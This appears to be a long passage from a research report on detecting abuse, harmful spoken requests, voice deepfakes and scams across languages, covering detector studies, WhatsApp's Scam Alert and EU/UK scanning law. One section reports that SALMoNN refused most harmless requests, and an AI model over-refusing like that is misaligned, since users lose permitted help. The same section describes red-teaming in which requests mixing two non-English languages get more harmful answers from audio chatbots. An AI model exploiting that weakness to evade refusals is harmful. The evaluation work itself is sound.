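An audio model can assess a recording directly, including its tone, without a transcript. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, tested this approach on 11,775 clips in ten Indian languages. They used a model called CLAP to turn each clip into an embedding, then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. The classifier's average macro-F1 was 76.6. In the five languages where a comparison was possible, it scored within one to three points of an earlier, fully trained system.

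CLAP's pretraining included only English audio and text, so it had not learned what the words in these clips meant. It was probably responding largely to how people sounded. That makes it useful in languages without good speech recognition, but it might miss a threat made in a calm voice or flag friends shouting about a cricket match. Sankaran and colleagues did not report separate scores for mixed speech.

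### Audio chatbots and mixed requests

Chatbots that accept speech also need to refuse harmful spoken requests. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine audio models on 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of these languages. An AI judge labelled each answer as refused, deflected or harmful, the same categories Akinode and colleagues used.

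| Answer | One language | English mixed with another | Two non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Deflected | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference to the average, and three of the nine models gave slightly or considerably fewer harmful answers. Mixing two languages other than English had a clearer effect. Refusals fell by about 12 points, while deflections rose by roughly seven and harmful answers by less than five.

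Eight of the nine models gave harmful answers more often when a request mixed two non-English languages than when it used one language. The exception was SALMoNN, an open model from 2024, whose rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. The average for the other eight rose from 15.3% to 22.2%. SALMoNN refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language and could barely transcribe speech, so its refusals are poor evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

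Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that misunderstanding cannot explain the rise in harmful answers, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request should give fewer of them. Mixing languages did make requests harder to understand, since the share of matching harmless requests that models answered helpfully fell from 70.9% for requests in one language to 55.7% for those mixing two non-English languages. The argument is persuasive when a model misunderstands a request completely. But a model could also grasp the topic and miss the detail that made the request harmful, and their test does not rule that out.

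The comparison also slightly exaggerates the effect of mixing, because the one-language average includes English, where models usually gave the fewest harmful answers, and the last column does not. The judge was also least reliable in that column, agreeing with human annotators 76.7% of the time, though most disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or only deflected the request.

All five languages are European and well resourced, and the speech was synthetic, with no background noise or hesitation. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices in the same five languages, without mixing them. Eight models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, had the highest rate of harmful answers in both studies, so synthetic voices alone don't explain its weakness.

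### African and South Asian voice notes

Some evidence on written mixtures of English and African languages comes from Akinode and colleagues, who included mixed prompts in six languages and had native speakers correct them. Mixing in English reduced the number of deflected answers, presumably because the models understood more, but it did not consistently increase harmful answers.

For speech, the African and Nepali studies measured transcription, and SpeechJBB measured safety only in European languages. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how often audio chatbots answer harmful requests in natural mixed African or South Asian speech, or how many harmful voice notes in such speech a moderation system would miss. Developers publish little that could fill this gap. Of the 38 speech models that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, only 11 had documented safety tests,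 almost all in English.

Ceccatelli and colleagues expect larger weaknesses in languages with less safety data. That may be true of models that understand those languages well, but other models may give fewer harmful answers because they misunderstand the speaker, as Command A+ did with romanised Bangla. A moderation system gets no such protection from misunderstanding, because it misses any threat it doesn't understand.

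Real recordings for such a test will be hard to obtain. Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 volunteers from research institutions, and only half agreed to release their recordings. In a follow-up survey, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves reading harmful content, and many feared being recognised by their voice. Synthetic speech avoids this problem, but tests that use it can badly underestimate the errors in real conversation, as Paudel's podcasts show.

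## Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar languages and compressed files

A deepfake detector analyzes the sound of a recording rather than the words, so it doesn't need a transcript and could work in languages that speech recognition handles badly. But developers train detectors on recordings in particular languages and file formats, and in tests from 2025 and 2026 the detectors made far more mistakes on others.

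### From sound to score

An audio detector usually has two parts. The first turns the recording into features, which are long lists of numbers that describe the sound. The second, a classifier, reduces the features to one score, and the recording counts as fake if the score passes a threshold. In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a typical combination, in which XLS-R, a speech model pretrained on many languages, supplies the features and a network called AASIST produces the score. AASIST can also work without a pretrained model.

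A classifier can learn to use any difference between the fake and genuine examples in its training data, even one unrelated to AI. If most of the genuine examples are noisy phone calls and most of the fakes are clean, it can learn that hiss means a recording is real. Language causes the same problem. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, point out that features from pretrained speech models also encode the speaker's language, which a classifier can easily confuse with signs of fakery.

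As with moderation classifiers, one threshold can fail across languages even if the detector scores every fake above every genuine recording within each language. Suppose genuine English voice notes score about 2 and fakes about 6, with the threshold at 4. If Tamil recordings all score three points higher, the detector flags every genuine Tamil note. Compression can shift scores in the same way. It can also bring genuine and fake scores so close together that no threshold separates them well.

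The equal error rate reflects only this last problem, because researchers choose its threshold after scoring the test set. In the Tamil example, the error rate would be zero.

### Fakes in 66 languages

In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 public detectors on 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages, which they made with 24 freely available speech generators. They counted 45 of the languages as low-resource because Common Voice, a public speech collection, had less than 100 hours of read speech in each. They kept each detector's threshold fixed at the value where it missed fake speech and flagged real speech at equal rates on six older test collections combined, five in English and one in Chinese.

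The table shows the share of fakes that four of the detectors caught.

| Language | AASIST3 | DF Arena 1B | SSL-AASIST | Nes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 87.1% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Hindi | 98.2% | 93.7% | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 99.6% | 70.1% | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Telugu | 73.7% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Indonesian | 100% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Welsh | 0.2% | 29.5% | 91.7% | 97.3% |
| Chechen | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

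A detector's result in one language is almost useless for predicting its result in another. In Borodin and colleagues' own averages, ten of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of fakes in low-resource languages than in all 66 languages, although the researchers write that several detectors degrade noticeably in the low-resource ones.

AASIST3 had the highest average detection rate, at 90%, but at the same threshold it had also flagged about 41% of the genuine recordings in the older collections. It may simply label most recordings as fake. The new collection contains no genuine speech, so it can't show whether this is the case. Borodin and colleagues left genuine speech out deliberately, since recordings from another source would differ from the fakes in microphone and setting as well as authenticity.

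The effect of the language is also hard to separate from that of the generator, because about two-thirds of the languages had only one generator. The researchers therefore compared pairs of languages that shared a generator. With the same Indian speech generator, one detector's catch rate differed by 75 percentage points between Hindi and Odia, which is good evidence that the generator alone doesn't determine the result. However, the researchers printed the most striking pairs, and a generator's default voice usually changes with the language, so some of the gap may come from the voice.

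### Distance from the training languages

Huang and colleagues controlled for the generator more tightly. They trained two detectors on English and Chinese only, then tested them on 46 languages. The training data included examples from all six generators used in the test, and all the genuine speech came from Common Voice. The table gives equal error rates.

| Test language | AASIST alone | AASIST with XLS-R |
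|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (in training) | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Spanish | 3.74% | 0.12% |
| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 other languages combined | 4.93% | 0.23% |

AASIST alone made over 30 times as many errors in Hindi as in English. With XLS-R, the error rate stayed below 1% in every language listed, probably because XLS-R was pretrained on many of them.

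Unfamiliar generators reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar languages did. When Huang and colleagues trained the XLS-R version on ASVspoof 2019, a widely used English collection, its error rate was 0.89% on that collection's test and 23.78% on their newer English and Chinese fakes. A detector that handles a new language well can therefore still fail on a newer voice-cloning tool.

The errors also depend on which languages are in the training data. Kim and colleagues trained and tested detectors on genuine and fake speech in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, using features from six pretrained speech models. They measured the distance between languages with a separate model that identifies languages from sound, and error rose with distance for all six sets of features. Detectors trained on one language had an average equal error rate of 7.4% on another language from the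 same region, but 15.7% when one language was from South Asia and the other from Southeast Asia.

The average error fell from 14.7% with one training language to 4.1% with five, although adding languages also added recordings. A fairer comparison keeps the number of languages at two. Training on two languages from the same region gave an average error of 13.7%, while training on one from South Asia and one from Southeast Asia gave 7.0%. With the mixed pair, every test language had a fairly close relative or neighbour in the training data.

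Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the language information. Using only genuine speech from the training languages, they estimated how the features change with the language, and subtracted that part:

new features = original features − part predicted from the language

This needs no recordings in the new language. For detectors trained on one language, it reduced the average error from 14.7% to 12.4%, which is useful but leaves most of the error.

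The most encouraging result comes from India, where Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, combined two pretrained speech models with a language model to build a detector called SATYAM. They trained it on six Indian languages and tested it on languages left out of the training, using two different splits. Its error rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, compared with 3.3% when it had trained on all the test languages. The error rate was still only 7.8% when they trained it on Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, and tested it on Indo-European ones, such as Hindi.

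AASIST had error rates of 27% and 31% in the same two splits, so training on varied languages was not enough by itself. Girish and colleagues made the fakes by passing genuine recordings through neural codecs, a kind of AI compression. SATYAM's low error rates therefore show that it can recognise this compression in new languages, but not that it would recognise a cloned voice from an ordinary speech generator.

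### Mixed speech and dialects

Hoang and Le (2026) built *VIETPRISM*, a Vietnamese dataset, from YouTube videos. It has 993 hours of genuine speech, nearly half of it in clips that mix in English. They cloned the speakers' voices with four generators and matched each fake to a genuine clip of the same person saying the same words. They tested five detectors, all trained on some Vietnamese.

Mixing languages raised the error rate by up to 7.1 points for fakes from the one commercial generator, but not for fakes from the three open ones. Hoang and Le suggest that commercial systems make smoother transitions between languages, but one commercial generator is too few to establish this. The mixed clips averaged fewer than three English words, so heavier mixing could have a different effect.

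The choice of generator mattered much more than mixing. One detector made no errors on fakes from a particular generator, while another from the same family got nearly every recording in that test wrong, scoring the fakes as more genuine than the real speech. Hoang and Le had run noise-removal software over the genuine recordings, and some detectors may have reacted to traces the software left.

Dialect affected some detectors much more than others. One had an error rate of 16.6% on southern Vietnamese and 28.7% on the southwestern dialect, while another ranged from 13.1% to 14.4% across all five dialect groups. The southwestern recordings came from only 30 speakers, so the first detector's higher error rate on them could partly reflect those speakers' voices or microphones.

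For *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made 387,000 short Arabic and Arabic-English videos, three-quarters of them fake. Most of the fakes changed only one or a few words of a genuine clip. An audio detector trained on older English data had an AUC of 0.39, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. After training on the new videos, it reached 0.73, or 0.86 without the videos in which only the picture was fake. The detector did worse on mixed Arabic-English speech than on Arabic alone, though Kuckreja and colleagues don't report by how much.

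Nineteen human viewers, most of them native Arabic speakers, also struggled and were right about 60% of the time. If their videos had the same share of fakes as the collection, always answering "fake" would have been right 75% of the time. Viewers did especially badly when the altered word was English, perhaps because voice cloning works better in English and people's tone changes when they switch languages. Like the Vietnamese result, this suggests that fakes in mixed speech may be harder to detect partly because they are more convincing, and not only because mixed speech confuses detectors.

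### What compression removes and adds

Detectors work best on files close to the original, but files from messaging apps and social media seldom are. As anlen and Wojciak explain in *TRIED* (2025), a report for the human rights organisation WITNESS, platforms often re-encode uploaded files. This can lower a file's quality and change its metadata, such as the record of when and how it was made. Each move to another platform can change the file again. Losing the metadata need not affect a detector that analyses only sound, but it deprives investigators of separate evidence about the file's origin.

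Sometimes analysts receive a re-recording instead of the original file. In 2025 WITNESS received audio of a supposed WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, discussed disrupting an election. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report that it arrived as a recording of the audio playing on another device. Re-recording adds the sound of the room and the second microphone, and loses some of the fine detail that detectors rely on.

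Ordinary compression formats such as MP3, AAC and Opus save space by discarding detail that listeners barely notice, which can also remove traces of synthesis. Neural codecs instead use one network to turn speech into a short sequence of codes and another to rebuild the sound from them. Many recent speech generators use the same kind of rebuilding network as their last step, so a genuine recording compressed with a neural codec can carry marks similar to those in AI-made speech.

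Many codec-based speech generators are proprietary, so some developers train detectors on genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec and label it "fake", as Girish and colleagues did. If a messaging app used such a codec to save bandwidth, a detector trained this way might flag everyone's voice notes as fake.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) tested this risk by compressing genuine and fake recordings from three existing collections with ordinary formats and seven neural codecs. The table gives the equal error rates of four detectors on In-the-Wild, a collection of English speech from the internet. The last three were trained on codec-processed speech labelled as fake.

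| Detector | Uncompressed | Ordinary format, 24 kbit/s | Ordinary format, 12 kbit/s | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.5% | 13.3% | 27.4% | 25.4% |
| W2V2-AASIST | 9.6% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 23.8% |
| MMS-300M | 2.5% | 4.0% | 19.3% | 38.4% |
| XLS-R-2B | 1.3% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary compression did little harm to the best detectors until the quality was very low, but neural codecs harmed all four. A detector with an equal error rate of 25% would be useless for screening a chat, because if 1% of the voice notes were fake, only about 3% of the notes it flagged would be fake.

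Abdullah and colleagues conclude that codec-trained detectors are the most fragile. This is clear on ASVspoof 2019, where the three codec-trained detectors had average error rates of 18% to 30% under neural codecs and the other four had 6% to 9%. It is less clear on In-the-Wild, where XLS-R-SLS got worse by about as much as W2V2-AASIST without any codec training. The remaining three detectors had error rates of at least 36% there before any compression, so compression could not make them much worse.

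The researchers also conclude that detectors often mistake genuine compressed speech for fakes. That is likely for detectors that learned to treat codec marks as evidence of fakery, but the equal error rates don't prove it, because they would also rise if compression made fakes look genuine. A direct test would keep each detector's original threshold and count how many genuine recordings it flagged before and after compression. The study used no files from messaging apps and didn't report results for Opus separately from MP3 and AAC, so the false-positive rate on real voice notes is still unknown.

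To make a detector less sensitive to codecs, Abdullah and colleagues trained one on pairs, each consisting of a recording and its compressed copy. Training reduced the sum

classification error + 0.7 × difference between the pair's features

so the detector learned to treat both versions alike. Its average error on neural codecs was 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for the seven existing detectors. But on uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings its error was 18.0%, up from 8.3% for a version trained without pairs. It also got worse on one of two collections of fakes from codec-based generators, with its error rising from 21.8% to 31.3%. Ignoring codec marks seems to cost a detector some real evidence as well.

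### Cases without a reliable result

Fact-checkers and journalists who can't judge a suspicious file themselves can send it to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes it to forensic specialists. The specialists got no reliable result in 36% of the cases they analysed, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*. The report behind that figure draws on just over 40 cases, so the 36% probably represents about 15 files. People are also more likely to ask for help with difficult files, so the share of unreliable results among all suspected fakes could be lower.

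WITNESS blames factors such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. The cases that anlen and Wojciak describe show how these problems arise:

- Loud music obscured possible traces of AI in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia.
- Overlapping voices hindered the analysis of a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTuber.
- A walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war had a different frequency range from the detectors' training data.
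- In another Sudanese recording, the tool could not process the speakers' language.

A voice note from a busy market could have several of these problems at once. Specialists can sometimes work around them by comparing the voice with verified recordings of the supposed speaker, but they need enough genuine speech. A method like this didn't help in a case about a local Venezuelan journalist, who had too few public recordings. Most relatives in a family chat would also have too few.

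The language gap also affects the human experts, who several times didn't know the language and had to rely on the detectors' results without being able to spot likely mistakes. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, they warned that missing training data limited the detectors' accuracy. Wojciak and anlen think audio detection is moving towards models that work equally well in every language.

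A confident mistake is worse than an inconclusive result, because a false alarm on genuine evidence can help people who want to dismiss it. In a test by Mexican journalists, a publicly available detector labelled an original photograph as manipulated. In Georgia, a tool flagged video evidence against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle, which experts recognised as ordinary edits.

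### When three tools agree

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit tries to reduce such mistakes by using several detectors. Its head, Raina, described the procedure in *Year of elections* in 2024. A bot on the unit's WhatsApp tipline offers short videos on spotting AI-made media in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, though the detectors do not necessarily work in the same languages. Staff review each file they receive and, if they suspect AI, run several commercial and free detection tools on it. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, outside forensic experts analyse the file. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. Partner newsrooms help with translation and regional context.

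Agreement between three deepfake detectors is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. For example, if each detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine files and their errors are independent, all three will flag a genuine file only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose all three learned from similar recordings, and 5% of genuine files have a feature, such as heavy compression, that fools all of them. Each tool still has a false-positive rate of 10%, but the chance that all three flag a genuine file is

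*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*³

where *s* is the share of genuine files that fool every tool, here 5%, and *r* is each tool's false-positive rate on the others, about 5.3%. The result is just over 5%, or 50 times the rate for independent tools.

| The tools' errors | Fakes flagged by all three | Genuine files flagged by all three | Flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 102 | 1 | 99% |
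| Half of each tool's false alarms are shared | 102 | 40 | 72% |
| Identical | 160 | 80 | 67% |

In the middle row, agreement among three tools is only slightly better evidence than the result from one tool, which would be right 67% of the time. The tools' separate error rates are the same in every row, so anyone looking only at those rates would miss the difference.

Real detectors share some mistakes. Four detectors tested by Borodin and colleagues, all using large pretrained speech models, each caught less than 3% of the fakes in Spanish, Indonesian and Icelandic, but at least 97% in Chechen. If a fact-checker ran any three of these on an Indonesian fake, all three would probably label it genuine. Under the Indian unit's rule, a fake that the tools all miss might never reach an expert. Similarly, the three codec-trained detectors in Abdullah and colleagues' study all got much worse on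 speech compressed with neural codecs.

Detectors built on the same pretrained model can make different errors, because their training data and thresholds also matter. Another XLS-R detector in the 66-language test caught 96% of the Indonesian fakes and all of the Spanish ones, but at its threshold it had also flagged about a third of the genuine recordings in the older collections. A fact-checking unit could measure how much its tools' errors overlap by running them on genuine voice notes in each language and counting how often they were wrong about the same file.

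The unit's expert review is a useful safeguard, but it adds little if the experts run similar detectors, and other kinds of evidence add more. In a case that Wojciak and anlen describe, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic by studying the rhythm and grammar of the speech.

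## Detecting misuse inside an encrypted app

The company running an end-to-end encrypted app can't run classifiers or deepfake detectors on its users' messages, but it can act on messages that users report and on information that encryption leaves visible. Software on a user's phone and group administrators can act on the content directly.

| Where detection happens | Information available | Possible action | Main gaps |
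|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | The last five messages from the reported sender or group | The company reviews them and can ban the account | Harm that nobody in the chat objects to |
| Account behaviour | Who messages whom, when and how often | The company limits or bans the account | Harm from accounts that behave normally |
| Forwarding labels and limits | The length of a message's forwarding chain | The app warns readers and slows the spread | New messages and one-to-one fraud |
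| Group administrators | Everything posted in the group | They delete messages or remove members | Private chats, and harm they overlook or approve of |
| A classifier on the phone | The message, before encryption or after decryption | The app warns the user | Whatever the model fails to recognise |

### Reports, account behaviour and forwarding limits

A user report gives the company readable content, but only after someone has received the message, by which time a scam victim may have paid. If the company sorts reports with a classifier that performs badly in Arabic, reporting will help Arabic speakers less.

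Monitoring account behaviour doesn't have this weakness, because the company never reads the messages. A new account that messages 500 strangers in an hour is suspicious in any language. But a school secretary who writes to 500 parents from a new number looks much the same, and a scammer who sends a single cloned voice note to a grandmother looks like an ordinary user.

Forwarding limits also work the same way in every language. Since April 2020, WhatsApp has let users pass on a message labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. The company says this cut the number of highly forwarded messages by over 70%. That figure measures spread, and the effect on harm could be much smaller or larger. Suppose 1,000 highly forwarded messages circulated before the limit and 100 of them were harmful. If the people who spread harmful messages are more persistent than those who forward jokes,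 the result might look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Harmless | 900 | 240 | −73% |
| All highly forwarded messages | 1,000 | 300 | −70% |

The total fell by 70%, but harmful messages could have fallen by only 40%, which would double their share of the total, or by as much as 90%. WhatsApp can't tell how much they fell because it can't read the messages. Part of the drop in the total may come from people copying text instead of forwarding it, which starts a new count. A message can also reach a thousand people in one large group without a long forwarding chain.

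The limit is still useful because slower spread gives fact-checkers more time to respond. But only about 1% of the donated messages from Uttar Pradesh carried the label, and the limit does nothing about harm in the rest.

In 2026, WhatsApp also tested labels for AI-made content in channels, its one-way public feeds. Whoever posts the content has to add the label. An honest publisher can label an illustration as AI-made, but someone passing off an AI-made picture of a flood as real has no reason to. If most honest publishers used the label, readers might take its absence as a sign that a picture is genuine.

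### Group administrators and AI

Group administrators can read everything in their group and usually know its language, jokes and members, but many avoid moderating. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which administrators of work and study groups tended to enforce rules, while those of public or close-knit groups mostly did not. Public groups often had too many messages to read. In family groups, social hierarchy made moderating difficult; a nephew might hesitate, for example, to delete his aunt's post about a false cancer cure.

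Nayak and colleagues studied whether AI could make the job easier. They interviewed 20 administrators in India, in Hindi or English, in sessions of about an hour. Each administrator first used Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft and refine rules for a group. The researchers then showed them mock-ups of a bot that, with the administrator's permission, would read the group's messages, flag inappropriate ones, suggest rules and send an alert when someone broke a rule.

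Administrators of large, formal or semi-formal groups, such as university and neighbourhood groups, found the chatbot useful. It suggested rules they had overlooked, and they expected summaries of problem messages to save them work. Administrators of small groups of friends or relatives saw little value in it. They relied on trust and unspoken rules, and some thought that written rules from an AI could damage relationships. Administrators of both kinds of group wanted to choose which suggestions to accept and to adjust their tone. Many also wanted ordinary members to have a say.

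The study gives evidence about what administrators would accept, but it didn't test whether the bot would detect anything, because the bot existed only as a series of screens. The participants were 20 to 40 years old, and all had started or finished a college-level degree. The researchers recruited some of them through acquaintances. An older administrator of a village group might react very differently.

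A working bot would also raise the same consent problem as data donation, because one administrator could give it access to everyone's messages. If the bot ran on a company's servers, those messages would no longer be private to the group unless the company used some form of protected processing. A model that runs on the phone doesn't send the messages anywhere.

### How Scam Alert works

WhatsApp's Scam Alert is an optional classifier that runs on the user's phone. Meta (2026) published a technical description in August, when a limited beta test began. The general release followed on 8 December, as Starks (2026) reported in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*.

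When a user turns the feature on, the app downloads a small model that Meta trained on scam conversations reported by users. The model checks incoming messages from people outside the user's contacts, using their wording and the structure of the conversation. If a message looks like a scam, the app pauses the chat before the user can type a reply. The app then explains the warning and shows where the sender appears to be writing from and any groups the two share. The sender doesn't see any of this.

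The user can then block and report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops Scam Alert from flagging it. A user who marks a chat as trusted can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received to help improve the model. Otherwise the messages stay on the phone, and Meta receives only anonymous totals of how many warnings appeared and how users responded.

The design misses some scams. The model doesn't check messages from contacts, so it would miss a thief who had taken over a cousin's account. Meta describes it as a text classifier and doesn't mention voice notes or pictures, so it probably also misses voice notes that use a cloned voice to ask for money. People also have to find the setting and turn it on, and those who know little about scams may be the least likely to do so.

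Most of Meta's description concerns a different risk, that someone could secretly change the model to look for something else, such as political messages. Several checks make this harder:

- Before any phone can download a version, Meta must record its digital fingerprint in a public log run by a third party. Nobody can alter or delete an entry.
- The internet company Cloudflare signs each version with a key that Meta doesn't hold, and the app refuses to load a model without a valid signature.
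- Download requests pass through a relay that removes the user's internet address, so the server can't pick out one person for a special version.
- Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that researchers can examine what it responds to.

These measures would make a secret change difficult to hide. They couldn't stop a government from openly ordering one.

### Languages and error rates

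Meta's August description does not mention any languages. Its release announcement says the feature is for "countries where English is widely spoken", as quoted in Williams's *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams* (2026). WhatsApp plans to add more languages in 2027, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announces Scam Alert on Android and iOS* (2026).

The phrase describes places rather than languages, which makes the coverage hard to judge. English is widely spoken in Nigeria and India, where people also often mix it with other languages. Meta doesn't explain what the model does with a scam in Nigerian Pidgin or romanised Hindi, or whether it checks such messages.

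Neither Meta's description nor the coverage of the release gives an error rate, overall or for any language. The training examples came from users' reports, which gives some reason to expect uneven results across languages. A language whose speakers seldom report scams would supply few examples, much as languages with few fact-checkers were missing from the tipline archives.

### The dispute over mandatory scanning

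Scam Alert warns a person who has chosen to use it and doesn't report to anyone else. Governments have considered a much more intrusive scanner that users can't switch off and that reports what it finds. Checking content on the device in this way is called client-side scanning, and the debate over it is mostly about child sexual abuse.

The argument for compulsory scanning on phones is strongest where everyone in a chat wants to hide a crime. Offenders who exchange abuse images won't report each other or turn on an optional classifier, and the chat's administrator is one of them. A groomed child may also be too frightened or too attached to the adult to report anything. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) says that companies' voluntary scanning helps to identify and rescue victims. When the legal basis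 for this scanning was about to lapse in spring 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. That warning was about voluntary detection by platforms, so it supports detection in general more than it supports compulsory scanning on phones.

Fraud is a weaker reason to make detection mandatory. The target of a scam would normally want a warning, so a voluntary tool can provide much of the protection. Turning warnings on by default, and making them easy to turn off, would answer most of the objection that vulnerable people won't switch the tool on, without reporting anyone's messages.

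Opponents object that mandatory scanning treats everyone as a suspect. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts that a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The software that now searches for abuse images could search for banned political material with only a change to its list or model. It would also give attackers another program to exploit on every phone. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU in December 2026 to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against such scanning.

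False alarms matter more when the software reports to the police than when it shows its user a warning. If a scanner checked a billion harmless messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would make 10,000 false reports a day, each of which could lead to an accusation of a very serious crime.

How serious these problems are depends on what the scanner looks for. To find known images, software compares each picture's fingerprint with a database of confirmed abuse material, which works the same way in any language. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, calls this technology effective and privacy-preserving. Detecting new images requires a classifier, and detecting grooming usually requires one that understands conversation. The eleven-language test covered hate speech, not grooming, but it gives little reason to assume that one model would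 be equally accurate in all 24 official EU languages, let alone in the other languages and language mixtures that families there use. The technical case for mandatory scanning is therefore much stronger for known images than for grooming, though the privacy objection applies to both.

### What EU and UK law allows

EU rules allow companies to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material, but they exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The previous temporary law expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension, and they adopted a replacement in July. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that the replacement runs until 3 April 2028 and that Parliament's amendments of 9 July added the exclusion for encrypted messages. A company that scanned WhatsApp chats for abuse material could not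 rely on the new law.

Companies that use these rules must publish yearly reports. According to the regulation's preamble, the reports should include the number and proportion of false positives for each technology. The preamble doesn't mention missed cases or a breakdown by language, so a company whose grooming detector hardly works in Hungarian could comply without revealing it.

Negotiators have been discussing a permanent law since the European Commission proposed one in 2022. That proposal would have allowed orders to scan encrypted content, but by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. They still disagreed about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches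 only for known material, on specific users, and with a judge's approval. Important points remained unsettled on 2 December, ahead of talks planned for 8 December, as Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

UK law goes further on paper. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. The Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption. The technology must first meet government-approved minimum standards of accuracy. A minister also told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible. The power could become much more important if the government decided that some form of client-side scanning was accurate enough. Neither this power nor the EU's rules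 cover fraud.

India, where much of the evidence on closed groups comes from, requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or other competent authority orders it in a serious case. They don't have to disclose the message's content. This could help police trace a rumour they already have a copy of, but it doesn't provide a way to detect misuse.

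### Why the miss rate is unknown

Whether a scanner is optional or compulsory, its users need to know how much it misses. An on-device classifier makes this especially hard to find out, because a scam that it fails to flag leaves no record with the company. Suppose 1,000 warnings appear in a week, and 800 of them are about real scams. The totals that Meta receives would be the same in both of these cases:

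| | Good classifier | Bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real scams | 800 | 800 |
| Warnings about harmless messages | 200 | 200 |
| Scams missed | 200 | 7,200 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |

Even the split between the first two rows is uncertain, since Meta has to infer it from what users do. Victims who are fooled by a scammer will mark the chat as trusted, so correct warnings to the people Scam Alert most needed to convince would look like false alarms.

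Users' responses give an estimate of precision, the share of warnings that are correct. Meta writes that these responses are essential for measuring the false-positive rate, but that rate also depends on how many harmless messages the model checked, and neither of Meta's two totals includes that number. Two hundred false warnings would be a rate of 2% if the model checked 10,000 harmless messages, but 0.02% if it checked a million.

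Meta could learn a little about the scams its model misses by running the model on scams that users report without having received a warning, though this would cover only scams that somebody noticed. Outsiders can't do this because they have neither the reports nor the totals.

### Audits of the released model and of real messages

Researchers outside Meta can obtain the model's weights, which they can't do for most commercial classifiers, and use the public log to confirm that the weights match the version on people's phones. They can run the model on their own computers over labelled conversations in English, Swahili or romanised Hindi, and count its errors in each language. They would need to use the app's threshold and supply whole conversations, since the model also responds to a conversation's structure. Because nothing has to go through Meta's servers, they can keep part of the test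 secret so that nobody can train the model to pass it.

The outside checks Meta describes have so far mostly concerned privacy. Before the beta test, invited researchers examined whether the app sent messages off the phone and whether the model detected anything other than scams. Meta says it will let researchers test the models on their own inputs and report failures or systematic ways to evade them. Paying for each weakness found is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't produce an error rate. Measuring an error rate requires choosing the test messages in advance and counting every result.

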